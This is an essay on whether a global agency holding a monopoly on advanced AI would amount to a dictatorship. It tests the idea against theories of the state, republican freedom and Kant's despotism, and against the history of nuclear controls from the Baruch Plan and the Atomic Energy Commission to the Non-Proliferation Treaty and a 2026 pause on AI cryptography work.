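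Christiano's comparison holds to the extent that a monopoly on force doesn't make a government a dictatorship, or Norway would be one. But the definition also covers North Korea, so an agency could resemble "any government" in this respect without resembling a good one. Weber himself used the word "dictatorship" loosely, even of British leaders who could lose the next election. He thought most members of Parliament were little better than yes-men behind a strong leader, and remarked that one might call this a dictatorship that exploited the emotions of the masses.

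The agency is also less like a state than it seems. Weber's state has a monopoly on the *right* to use force. Other people may use force where the state lets them, as security guards do, and in many countries citizens own guns. An agency that licensed powerful computers would have a similar monopoly, but an agency that alone had the computers would monopolise the capability as well as the right.

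Weber classified states by this kind of difference. When a ruler's followers owned their own means of war and administration, the ruler had to share power with them. An army that the ruler fed and armed from his own stores depended on him completely. If only the agency had advanced technology, everyone else would have even less to bargain with than that army.

### Can the rulers lose?

Many political scientists ignore how much force a government has and look at whether it can lose an election. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2009), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, sorted the governments of 199 countries between 1946 and 2008 into democracies and dictatorships, with nothing in between. They started from Adam Przeworski's account of a contested election: nobody knows the result beforehand, the winner actually takes office, and further elections of the same kind follow at regular intervals.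 They turned this into four rules, and a government has to satisfy all of them to count as a democracy:

- Voters choose the chief executive, or elect the body that does.
- Voters elect the legislature.
- More than one party competes.
- Power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office.

A government that holds elections can still be a dictatorship. Of the 1,457 legislative elections between 1946 and 1996, 728 took place under governments that Cheibub and colleagues class as dictatorships.

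The last rule causes the most trouble, because a popular government that would leave office if it lost looks the same as one that would refuse. Malaysia's ruling party won an absolute majority in the first two elections after independence. When it fell short in 1969, the government declared a state of emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost in 1993, and then let the opposition take over. Botswana's ruling party had won eight apparently fair elections in a row, so nobody could tell which kind of government it was. Cheibub and colleagues classified Botswana as a dictatorship but flagged this as a possible mistake. The party lost in 2024, 58 years after independence, and stepped down.

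An agency under an elected world assembly would start out like Botswana. It could satisfy the first three rules on its opening day, but nobody would know whether its leaders would leave office until voters tried to remove them. Unlike the mistake about Malaysia, a mistake about the agency could affect the whole world and might be permanent.

It is also unclear who would elect the assembly. China has no contested national elections, and Cheibub and colleagues list Russia among the countries where incumbents always win. If those governments chose their delegates, the delegates would answer to them, and the assembly would be only partly elected. The problem is clearer with the governing council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. American voters could replace the government that sends one of its members, but Chinese citizens could not replace theirs, and people in other countries could replace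 neither government.

However, the head of the agency would not have to stand for election. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that authorities with one specialised job, such as courts, statistics offices and the bodies that set interest rates, are almost certainly better appointed than elected. It is usually clear what the public needs from them, and officials who have to win votes are tempted to please their supporters instead.

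For this dispute, the best definition of dictatorship is rule by a person or group that the ruled cannot remove by regular, lawful means. Under this definition, an appointed agency is not a dictatorship if elected representatives can dismiss its leaders and voters can dismiss the representatives. A board that fills its own vacancies would count as one, even if its members vote for a new chair every four years.

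### Dictators with a job to finish

In republican Rome, "dictator" was the title of a lawful office. In an emergency, a consul appointed someone to it for at most six months to do a particular job, such as winning a war. The German jurist Carl Schmitt built on this history in a 1921 book on dictatorship. In his account, a *commissioned* dictator takes power under an existing constitution and suspends parts of it in order to save it. A *sovereign* dictator overrides the existing order and claims to act for the people in founding a new one, as the National Convention did in revolutionary France. Only the commissioned dictator has a task that someone else sets and can declare finished.

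Calling the agency a dictatorship would be more accurate, but less damning, if its critics meant a commissioned dictator. A body that holds back AI until researchers can make it safe resembles the Roman office of dictator, and the ban that the Future of Life Institute wants would end once stated conditions were met.

But the job of guarding against the next dangerous invention may never end. A Roman dictator could step down when the war was over, whereas the agency could always truthfully report that the danger continued.

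A written time limit helps only if somebody independent decides whether to renew it. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. A Nazi-controlled Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, had written in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. For a technology agency, that would be whoever decides when AI is safe enough for the controls to end. If the agency decides this alone, using research that nobody else may carry out, it is much closer to a sovereign dictator than to a commissioned one, whatever its charter says.

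### The doorkeeper

Pettit's main concern is what rulers could do to people while in office. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, freedom means not being subject to another person's will, even a kind person's.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them whenever he likes. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them. This is domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will.

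Suppose a board licenses all powerful computers, nobody can remove its members, and it grants every reasonable application for thirty years. On Berlin's view, the applicants have lost little freedom, since only actual interference reduces it. He also saw no necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule. On Pettit's view, the applicants have been unfree the whole time. A biologist who wants to criticise the board in public but needs it to renew her permit next spring would probably agree with Pettit.

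Pettit argues that a state can govern people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling how it makes and applies laws. He proposes a "tough-luck test", under which people who lose out from a decision should have reason to think that they were unlucky, rather than that somebody hostile or indifferent to their interests was in charge.

To pass this test, a government needs more than elections. It also needs internal limits, such as the rule of law and entrenched rights, and people need ways to challenge its decisions in court, in the media and through protest. An agency could therefore answer to an elected assembly and still dominate the people it regulates. For example, it might refuse a company's project and not say why, on the grounds that explaining the danger would show others how to cause it.

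Pettit also argues that a state does not dominate its people merely by existing, even though almost everyone has to live under some state, because the worldwide system of states is the unintended result of many separate actions. A new controlling agency could not use this excuse. Its founders would have to make it inescapable on purpose, since a country that could opt out could build the forbidden machine. If this excuse depends on nobody having planned the system, the founders would have to justify the agency's existence as well as its decisions.

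Another condition is even harder to meet. Pettit thinks that citizens with general support should be able to overthrow a constitutional framework by means outside the constitution, ideally peaceful ones. Against a singleton they could succeed only if it chose to give way, so they would still be subject to its will.

### If no government has the right to rule

All of these tests treat a decent democratic government as an acceptable standard. Philosophical anarchists do not, and this turns Christiano's comparison around.

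Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that authority is the right to command and to be obeyed, while every person has a duty to be autonomous, that is, to decide for themselves what they ought to do. An autonomous person may do what the law requires because it is right, or because disobedience would be harmful, but not simply because the law requires it. Wolff concluded that no existing state has legitimate authority. Majority voting doesn't help, because the minority must still obey decisions it rejected. The only exception he allowed in principle was a direct democracy in which everyone agreed to every law.

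Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion in 2013 by asking why governments may do things that would be outrageous if anyone else did them. In his example, a man catches local vandals, locks them in his basement and demands that his neighbours pay for the service. Few people would think the neighbours owed him anything. Huemer considered the usual reasons for treating governments differently, including a social contract, democratic voting and good consequences, and argued that none of them gave the state a special right to coerce people or a claim to their obedience.

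Wolff and Huemer deny that governments have legitimate authority, so for them, showing that the agency is no worse than a government does not justify it. Yet a narrow agency might do better by Huemer's standards than an ordinary state does. Huemer accepts that if the passengers in a sinking lifeboat refuse to bail out the water, somebody may force them to, but only as far as is needed to keep the boat afloat. A state goes beyond this limit when it taxes people to pay for an opera house, but an agency that used force only against people who were about to cause a catastrophe might stay within it.

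The agency would forbid whole classes of factories and computers because a few of them might lead to disaster, and the evidence for that is disputed. Most of the people it stopped would not be about to cause one. Huemer's lifeboat example supports action in a clear emergency much better than it supports a permanent office with a general claim to obedience.

Even someone who is not an anarchist can accept that the comparison with governments helps the case for the agency only if whatever justifies governments also justifies the agency. Some people argue, for instance, that residents accept a state's authority by choosing not to leave, but that argument can't justify an agency with worldwide power, because nobody could leave its territory.

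### What disappears when there is no outside

Other countries limit how badly one country's failures can turn out. Bostrom, who counted this among the drawbacks of a singleton, named five ways in which they do it:

- **Competition.** Rivals overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system.
- **Intervention.** Other states can invade or put pressure on it.
- **Emigration.** Some of its people can leave.
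- **Imported ideas.** Science and technology from elsewhere eventually reach it.
- **Example.** Better-run societies give its reformers or revolutionaries something to copy.

An agency that controlled only technology would leave some of this intact. Countries would still exist, and someone who disliked Hungary's taxes could move to Portugal. But nobody could move away from the agency's own rules, and if it banned a harmless line of medical research, no other country could do the research and show that the ban was a mistake. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies. The agency could do something similar by letting countries set their own rules for everything below the danger line, but it could also choose not to.

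These correctives do not always work. North Korea has had a far richer and freer neighbour for more than half a century, and its people still cannot remove their rulers. Defenders of world government can fairly reply that national sovereignty protects many tyrants.

Some evidence suggests that outside competition still matters. In a model by the economist Hugh-Jones, competition between states partly substitutes for democracy. Rulers have to invest in public goods or workers and capital will leave, so citizens fight less hard for democracy and rulers resist it less. In post-war data, countries changed their level of democracy less often when their neighbours were financially open, as the model predicts. This evidence is indirect, because open financial markets help money move more than they help people move, and a stable level of democracy may be a low one. If the model is right, though,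 people under an agency they cannot leave would need more political control over it than over a state.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He preferred separate states, despite the wars between them, to a single power that absorbed the others. He thought that laws weaken as a government expands, and that "a soulless despotism" would destroy the seed of good and finally decay into anarchy.

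Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two main reasons for this fear in Kant's other writings. One is that a world ruler would have no neighbours to fear. A ruler with dangerous neighbours needs wealth, and Kant believed that people produce little wealth without some freedom, so "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". The other reason is distance. Kant relied on citizens who argued about politics in public to restrain their rulers, and people lose interest in abstract decisions by a remote authority. Fang supports this with research that found less political participation in larger communities. But the research was about municipalities, which are far smaller than a world state, and a rule about who may own which computer would probably hold people's attention better than most global policies.

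Scholars disagree about what Kant was warning against. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, disputes the standard view that Kant rejected a world federation as an ideal. According to Fang, she thinks Kant objected to creating a world state by force. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and feared what an established world state might become. On Kleingeld's reading, the warning applies to a country that wins the AI race and imposes its control on everybody else, but not to a consortium that countries join freely. On Fang's reading, it applies to both.

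Kant also defined despotism as government in which the same person or body makes the laws and carries them out. He thought a democracy without this separation was despotic too. By his standard, an agency that wrote the limits on computing power, inspected the data centres and punished the offenders would be despotic even if the whole world had elected it. The obvious remedy is for an assembly to write the rules and the agency only to enforce them.

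Several modern philosophers followed Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. John Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought it would pursue its own interests at the expense of the states beneath it, as other organisations do. Michael Walzer was more worried about culture, because some communities and most orthodox religions need a degree of separation to pass on their way of life.

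Other people concluded that the atomic bomb had made a world government necessary. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for one that would have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", under a constitution that governments and nations had approved. He was proposing a technology monopoly, though a constitutional one. The philosopher Attila Tanyi notes that, more recently, Luis Cabrera and Torbjörn Tännsjö have held that only a world state can deal adequately with threats such as nuclear war and climate change.

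The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further and thinks a world state is inevitable. He argues that states struggle for recognition from one another as individuals do, and that ever more destructive weapons make it harder for powerful states to ignore the demands of weaker ones. Wendt's world state would control organised violence, but would not need a single army or leader, and could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. This answers Walzer's objection well, but is a weaker answer to Rawls and Waltz, because a body that decides only when to use force can still use it for its own ends.

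Thomas Pogge would divide authority among several levels instead of leaving it all with sovereign states or giving it all to a single centre. A world body would have the final say on some matters and states on others. Christiano's singleton-lite is easiest to defend as one level in such a system, with authority only over dangerous technology.

Tännsjö objects that nobody can divide sovereignty this way, because somebody has to decide which questions belong to which level. An agency for AI would constantly face disputes over what it controls, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or help a hospital read scans. If the agency settled these disputes itself, its powers would be limited only for as long as it wished. An independent court could settle them, as courts do in federal countries, but only if the agency obeyed rulings against it.

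### Five cases

Some of the most powerful bodies in this dispute, most clearly companies, are not trying to govern anybody. Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a world dominated by the leading AI models is "authoritarian in structure", whatever the people in charge intend. The same company trains the model, owns the infrastructure it runs on, and can change the terms of use without asking anyone. Users have no vote and cannot take their history with one system to a competitor.

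Stanger's example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model to about 50 chosen partners instead of releasing it. She accepts that the decision may have been responsible, but no public body took part in it. She also does not trust the watchdogs that companies create for themselves. Facebook's Oversight Board received more than $200 million, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board.

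Stanger also writes that people inside these systems have no exit. At present this is an exaggeration, because dissatisfied customers can start again with another company, and governments can still regulate every company. It would be accurate if one company got so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up and governments could not overrule it. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and domination by private parties (*dominium*).

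The table applies the main tests to such a company and to four other cases. The recognised nuclear powers are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

| Case | Does it have a monopoly on legitimate force? | Can the people under it remove its leaders lawfully? | Does someone else set its task and decide when it ends? | Can it interfere with people at will? | What outside it could correct it? |
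|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic state | Yes, at home | Yes | Yes, for emergency powers | Not if voters, courts and the press control it | Other states, emigration, foreign ideas |
| The recognised nuclear powers | At home only | Their own citizens can in three of the five; foreigners can in none | No | Yes, over weaker states without protection | One another |
| A technology agency under an elected world assembly | Over the technology, if people accept it | Yes, through the assembly | Yes, if the assembly can close it | Not if people can also contest its decisions | Very little |
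| The same agency under an irremovable board | Over the technology, if people accept it | No | No | Yes | Very little |
| A company with a decisive lead | No, unless it takes over from the state | No, though investors may be able to | No | Yes | Very little |

The choice of definition hardly changes the verdict on the irremovable board. It is a dictatorship by both the electoral test and the broader test of removal, it dominates people in Pettit's sense, and it resembles Schmitt's sovereign dictator. If it also writes its own rules, it is a despotism in Kant's sense. Berlin might have said that people under a gentle board were largely free, but the board would still be a dictatorship. Only Weber's definition gives no grounds for condemning it, and he was defining states. The critics of 2016 were right about an agency like this, however good its intentions.

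A well-run democratic state passes every test except the anarchists', which no government passes.

Opinions differ most about the agency under an elected assembly. It is not a dictatorship if the assembly can actually dismiss its leaders, so Christiano's claim can be true of it. Cheibub and colleagues would first want to see the leaders voted out. Kant would ask who writes the rules, and Pettit would ask whether a refused applicant could appeal. Good design could satisfy all of these demands, but people would no longer have other countries to go to when their own government fails, so "only another government" would be an understatement.

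The nuclear powers are a hard case because it is unclear whom they rule. A British voter can help to remove the prime minister who controls Britain's weapons, but a Kenyan cannot. Britain doesn't tax Kenyans or make their laws, so calling it their dictator would stretch the word, although its power over them might still count as domination. The philosopher James Bohman says that democracies in general can dominate people who are not their citizens. The agency's defenders drew a comparison with nuclear weapons in 2016, but there are several nuclear powers, and each has to reckon with the others. They also mostly use their weapons to deter attacks, while the agency would decide every day what people everywhere could build.

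The company would dominate people well before it became a dictatorship. Someone whose work depends on its model is already at the company's mercy if there is no substitute. The company would become a dictatorship only when people had to obey it and no government could protect them, which could happen without anyone declaring a new regime.

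## How have real technology monopolies behaved?

Whether an agency would keep to its charter depends on how people behave when they alone control something. The history is long and mixed, though in 2016 both sides appealed to nuclear controls as if the lesson were obvious. That history includes an agency that was proposed but never created.

### The world agency of 1946

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. That March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It is better known as *The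 Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, although Oppenheimer shaped most of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by the Atomic Archive.

The consultants did not believe it would be enough for countries to promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. If every country ran its own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful plant was secretly being used for an unlawful purpose. The consultants wanted the Authority to own everything dangerous. Anyone else's uranium mine would then be a warning, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

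| The Authority would own and run | The Authority would license | Countries and private bodies could do freely, with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium mines, refineries and stockpiles | Small research reactors | Chemical separation and purification of radioactive isotopes |
| Plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium | Reactors for making radioactive materials | Most other research on the uses of atomic energy |
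| Its own research on atomic explosives | Power stations of a safe design | |

Even the licensed reactors would run on fuel leased from the Authority. This fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with other isotopes to make it hard to use in a bomb. The licences would go to governments, which would deal with their own companies and universities. The Authority would send scientists to visit the reactors, but apart from controlling raw materials it would do no large-scale inspection.

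This is close to Christiano's sketch, in which the police only have to notice a parallel industry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also plans for the counterbalance that his critics asked for, by spreading the plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its own soil, it would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to matter in a war, and other countries would have similar plants. The Authority would have at most a token guard. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, and the consultants wanted the Authority to take over only what security required.

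That is a much better answer than anyone gave in 2016, but it would be harder to repeat with AI, because a government that seized a data centre containing a finished model could start using the model that day.

The weak point was the boundary between safe and dangerous work. The consultants wanted the charter to define it as far as possible, but new discoveries would move it, and the Authority would study explosives so that it always learned of such discoveries first. The consultants were also too confident about denaturing. In 1962 American scientists exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which many people had thought unsuitable for bombs. An agency that had licensed reactors on the assumption that their plutonium was unsuitable would have had to take some of them back.

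Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American version to the UN on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) opens with a choice "between the quick and the dead". Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

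The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up controls later. On 24 July he rejected the American plan. The Authority would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, and the United States could count on the majority, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote didn't resolve the dispute.

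People called the plan a world government, including Oppenheimer, one of its inventors. He wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that June that it would set one up in the field of atomic energy, where nations would give up their sovereignty, and he meant this as a recommendation. Soviet officials complained more about American domination than about tyranny in general. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly in October that the plan would protect an American monopoly, and Gromyko later objected that the Authority's powers would intrude on the economic life of every country. Some of the plan's admirers gave the Soviets reason to worry. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, threatening war if necessary.

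The dispute over the veto inspired the best speeches, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks.

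The plan supports the defenders' claim that a technology monopoly can have a narrow job, an overseer and no army, but it doesn't show whether the staff would have stayed within those limits. It also supports the critics' suspicion that a country invited to join a rival's world agency will see the agency as a tool of the rival.

### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. It did not rule the world in those years, or even get its way in much of it. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June, and Mao's armies conquered most of China. When US Secretary of State James Byrnes met Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov in London in September 1945, Molotov asked, apparently as a joke, whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The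 historian David Holloway argues that Stalin deliberately acted unimpressed so that nobody would think the bomb could intimidate him.

One reason for this poor return is that there were hardly any bombs. According to figures that the Department of Energy declassified decades later, the American stockpile grew like this:

- **1945:** 2
- **1946:** 9
- **1947:** 13
- **1948:** 50
- **1949:** 170

Most of the early American atomic bombs were sets of parts that a trained team had to assemble. During the Berlin blockade the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not the specially modified type that could carry an atomic bomb. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the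 Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army would still have been able to overrun much of Europe.

Domestic politics also restrained the government. Voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years. President Truman kept the decision to use the bomb for himself, and when the military asked for custody of the weapons in 1948, he left them with a civilian agency. To launch an unprovoked attack, the government would have needed Congress, the press and its allies to tolerate it.

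Truman's restraint is harder to measure. Lilienthal recorded him saying in July 1948 that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But Truman had ordered its use in 1945, and he let his officers plan to use it again. Others were keener to use it, including the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on weapons and favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. A different president might have listened to people like him, but would still have had only 13 bombs in 1947.

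The shortage of bombs seems to explain the most, but it applies least to a singleton-lite, which would by design have all of the decisive technology and enough of it to defeat any challenger. Bombs are also of little use for governing. A country can threaten to destroy a city with a bomb, but it can't use one to collect taxes, read the mail or find out who is organising a strike. An agency with sole use of advanced AI could do all of these things, and it would need fewer human employees whose refusal might stop it. Domestic checks would still apply if the agency belonged to a democratic country, but the founders of a world agency would have to create new ones, and in either case restraint would depend on who ran the agency.

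The Americans also never stopped everybody else from developing the technology, as Christiano's agency would have to do every day. They kept secrets and bought up uranium, but they did not bomb Soviet laboratories. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned in 1946 that the monopoly "will inevitably disappear", and it did so sooner than General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected. Spies helped the Soviets build their first bomb, which was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

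Even an ally of the United States would not accept being left out of its nuclear monopoly. British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets. Within months, Britain decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

The United States did not become a dictatorship at home or abroad during its four years as the only country with nuclear weapons, as defenders of a monopoly can fairly point out. But that monopoly was weak, brief and unenforced, so it provides little evidence about how a strong one would turn out.

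### A civilian monopoly inside a democracy

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a better test. Congress created it in 1946, and on 1 January 1947 it took over the wartime bomb project, including nearly 38,000 contractor employees and about 4,000 government workers. The president appointed five civilian commissioners to run it, with the Senate's consent. The first chairman was Lilienthal, and the AEC was a national version of the Authority he had designed for the world.

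By law, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material in the United States, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide operated the plants as government contractors. The law also barred patents on atomic weapons.

The AEC's control over knowledge went even further. The law defined all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power as "restricted data" unless the AEC had released it. This applied even if no official had classified the information, so a physicist working alone could, in principle, have an idea that was illegal to share. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States risked life imprisonment or death.

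The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

Congress oversaw the AEC through an unusually strong committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could draft laws as well as hold hearings. In 1957 it usefully brought scientists together to debate fallout in public. But its members had access to secrets that their colleagues lacked, so few others in Congress could contradict them. They also generally wanted more atomic energy of every kind. Senator Brien McMahon, while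 chairman, campaigned for the hydrogen bomb when most of the AEC's commissioners opposed it. A committee this keen on its agency's work may notice when the agency does too little but fail to notice when it goes too far.

The monopoly loosened in 1954, when a new law let private companies build and own reactors under licence. Companies could not own the fuel until Congress changed the law again in 1964. In the terms of the 2016 argument, the AEC went from being the only user of the technology to mostly licensing it, at least outside weapons. It now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

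Its record includes serious abuses:

- **Experiments on people.** Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the bomb project, and at the very end for the AEC, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an AEC official wrote that the agency should release no document about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. From 1963 to 1973 the AEC paid researchers to irradiate the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington.
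- **Fallout.** The government exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada from 1951 to 1962, while the AEC assured people living downwind that they had little to fear. In a pamphlet of 1957 it advised them not to worry. The National Cancer Institute later calculated how much radioactive iodine Americans had absorbed, and the resulting estimates of extra thyroid cancers run from about 11,000 to 212,000. After the Castle Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that the boat must have been inside the danger zone. It had been outside.
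- **The Oppenheimer hearing.** In 1954 the AEC held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, was a security risk. The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence against him. The commissioners voted four to one to deny him access to secrets, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

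The people responsible for this were officials of an elected government, not a dictatorship, and they worked under a committee with the legal right to know. Secrecy let them hide mistakes from people who might have objected, and it protected them for a long time. A presidential committee published a full account of the radiation experiments only in 1995, after a reporter, Eileen Welsome, had tracked down the names of some of the plutonium patients, most of whom were dead.

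The AEC nevertheless lost its power through ordinary legal and political means. In 1971 a federal court found that its rules on the environmental effects of reactors made "a mockery" of the law. Independent scientists challenged its claims about what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water, and some of the AEC's own experts shared their doubts. Critics in Congress had come to think it was a mistake for one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In October 1974 Congress passed, and President Ford signed, a law that abolished the AEC and split its work between two new agencies, one for regulation and one for research and weapons.

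One question left unanswered in 2016 was how anyone could dismantle such an agency. The best answer a defender could give is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had exclusive control of the most dangerous technology of its day and was abolished peacefully. But Congress kept the monopoly on weapons, which moved to the new research agency and later to the Department of Energy. The rule on restricted data is still in force. The AEC also never had the means to resist. The president and the armed forces answered to the voters separately, and by the 1960s the military had custody of most of the bombs. A world agency with the best technology and no government above it would be in a stronger position to resist than the AEC was.

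The critics were right about how secrecy affects a powerful agency, even under elected leaders, but as Christiano said, it need not end in dictatorship.

### The club and its inspectors

By the time the AEC closed, most of the world had accepted a very different arrangement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these states get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects the nuclear plants of the members without nuclear weapons.

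President Kennedy said in 1963 that he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Nine countries are known or believed to have the bomb today. The four outside the recognised five got there in different ways:

- **Israel** never joined the treaty and has never officially admitted having the bomb.
- **India** never joined either. Its first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.
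- **Pakistan** also stayed out, and built centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.
- **North Korea** joined in 1985, announced that it was leaving in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

South Africa went the other way. It built six bombs and took them apart before joining in 1991.

So the 2016 reply to Lumifer, that the controls had stopped most countries, is right that most countries have not built nuclear weapons, but it is less certain that the controls were the reason. Many countries never wanted a bomb. Others, including West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to give up their programmes. The treaty made all of this easier by giving governments reason to expect that their neighbours would also hold back. Nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would have been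 without it.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 concluded that inspection could not succeed while countries ran their own dangerous plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to run such plants, and its inspections have worked better than the report predicted, but they have failed where it expected. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in others nearby. Iran's enrichment of uranium raised the same difficulty for two decades, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons. Under the 1946 plan, a national enrichment plant would have been illegal whatever its stated purpose.

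The IAEA's inspections have restricted ordinary people's freedom very little. The agency watches about 1,300 facilities and other locations, and few people will ever meet one of its inspectors. The burden falls mainly on those who work with nuclear materials or sell specialised equipment. This is mostly a matter of luck, because hardly anyone wants enriched uranium at home and making it takes a large factory. Computer chips are in all kinds of everyday products, so an inspection regime for AI would restrict people this little only if it could be limited to the largest data centres.

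Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has done far more harm. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, mainly on the grounds that Iraq had forbidden weapons. The inspectors were right, and the war and the violence that followed killed hundreds of thousands of people. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Israel itself had never done so.

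The five recognised nuclear powers also accepted only loose limits on themselves. The American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for years after the treaty took effect, and each of the five can veto Security Council action against itself. Baruch had refused to allow that veto and got no agreement, but nearly every country signed the treaty, which left the veto in place.

This record supports the defenders' claim that the world can restrict a dangerous technology without watching everyone. No single agency was in charge, so the record does not show that one is needed. It also bears out the critics' fear that whoever has the force will decide when the rules have been broken, regardless of what inspectors report.

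### The codebreaking pause of 2026

A smaller monopoly may be forming around encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the American government that their unreleased models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

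The administration asked the companies to pause, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped since November. In the Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the same sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

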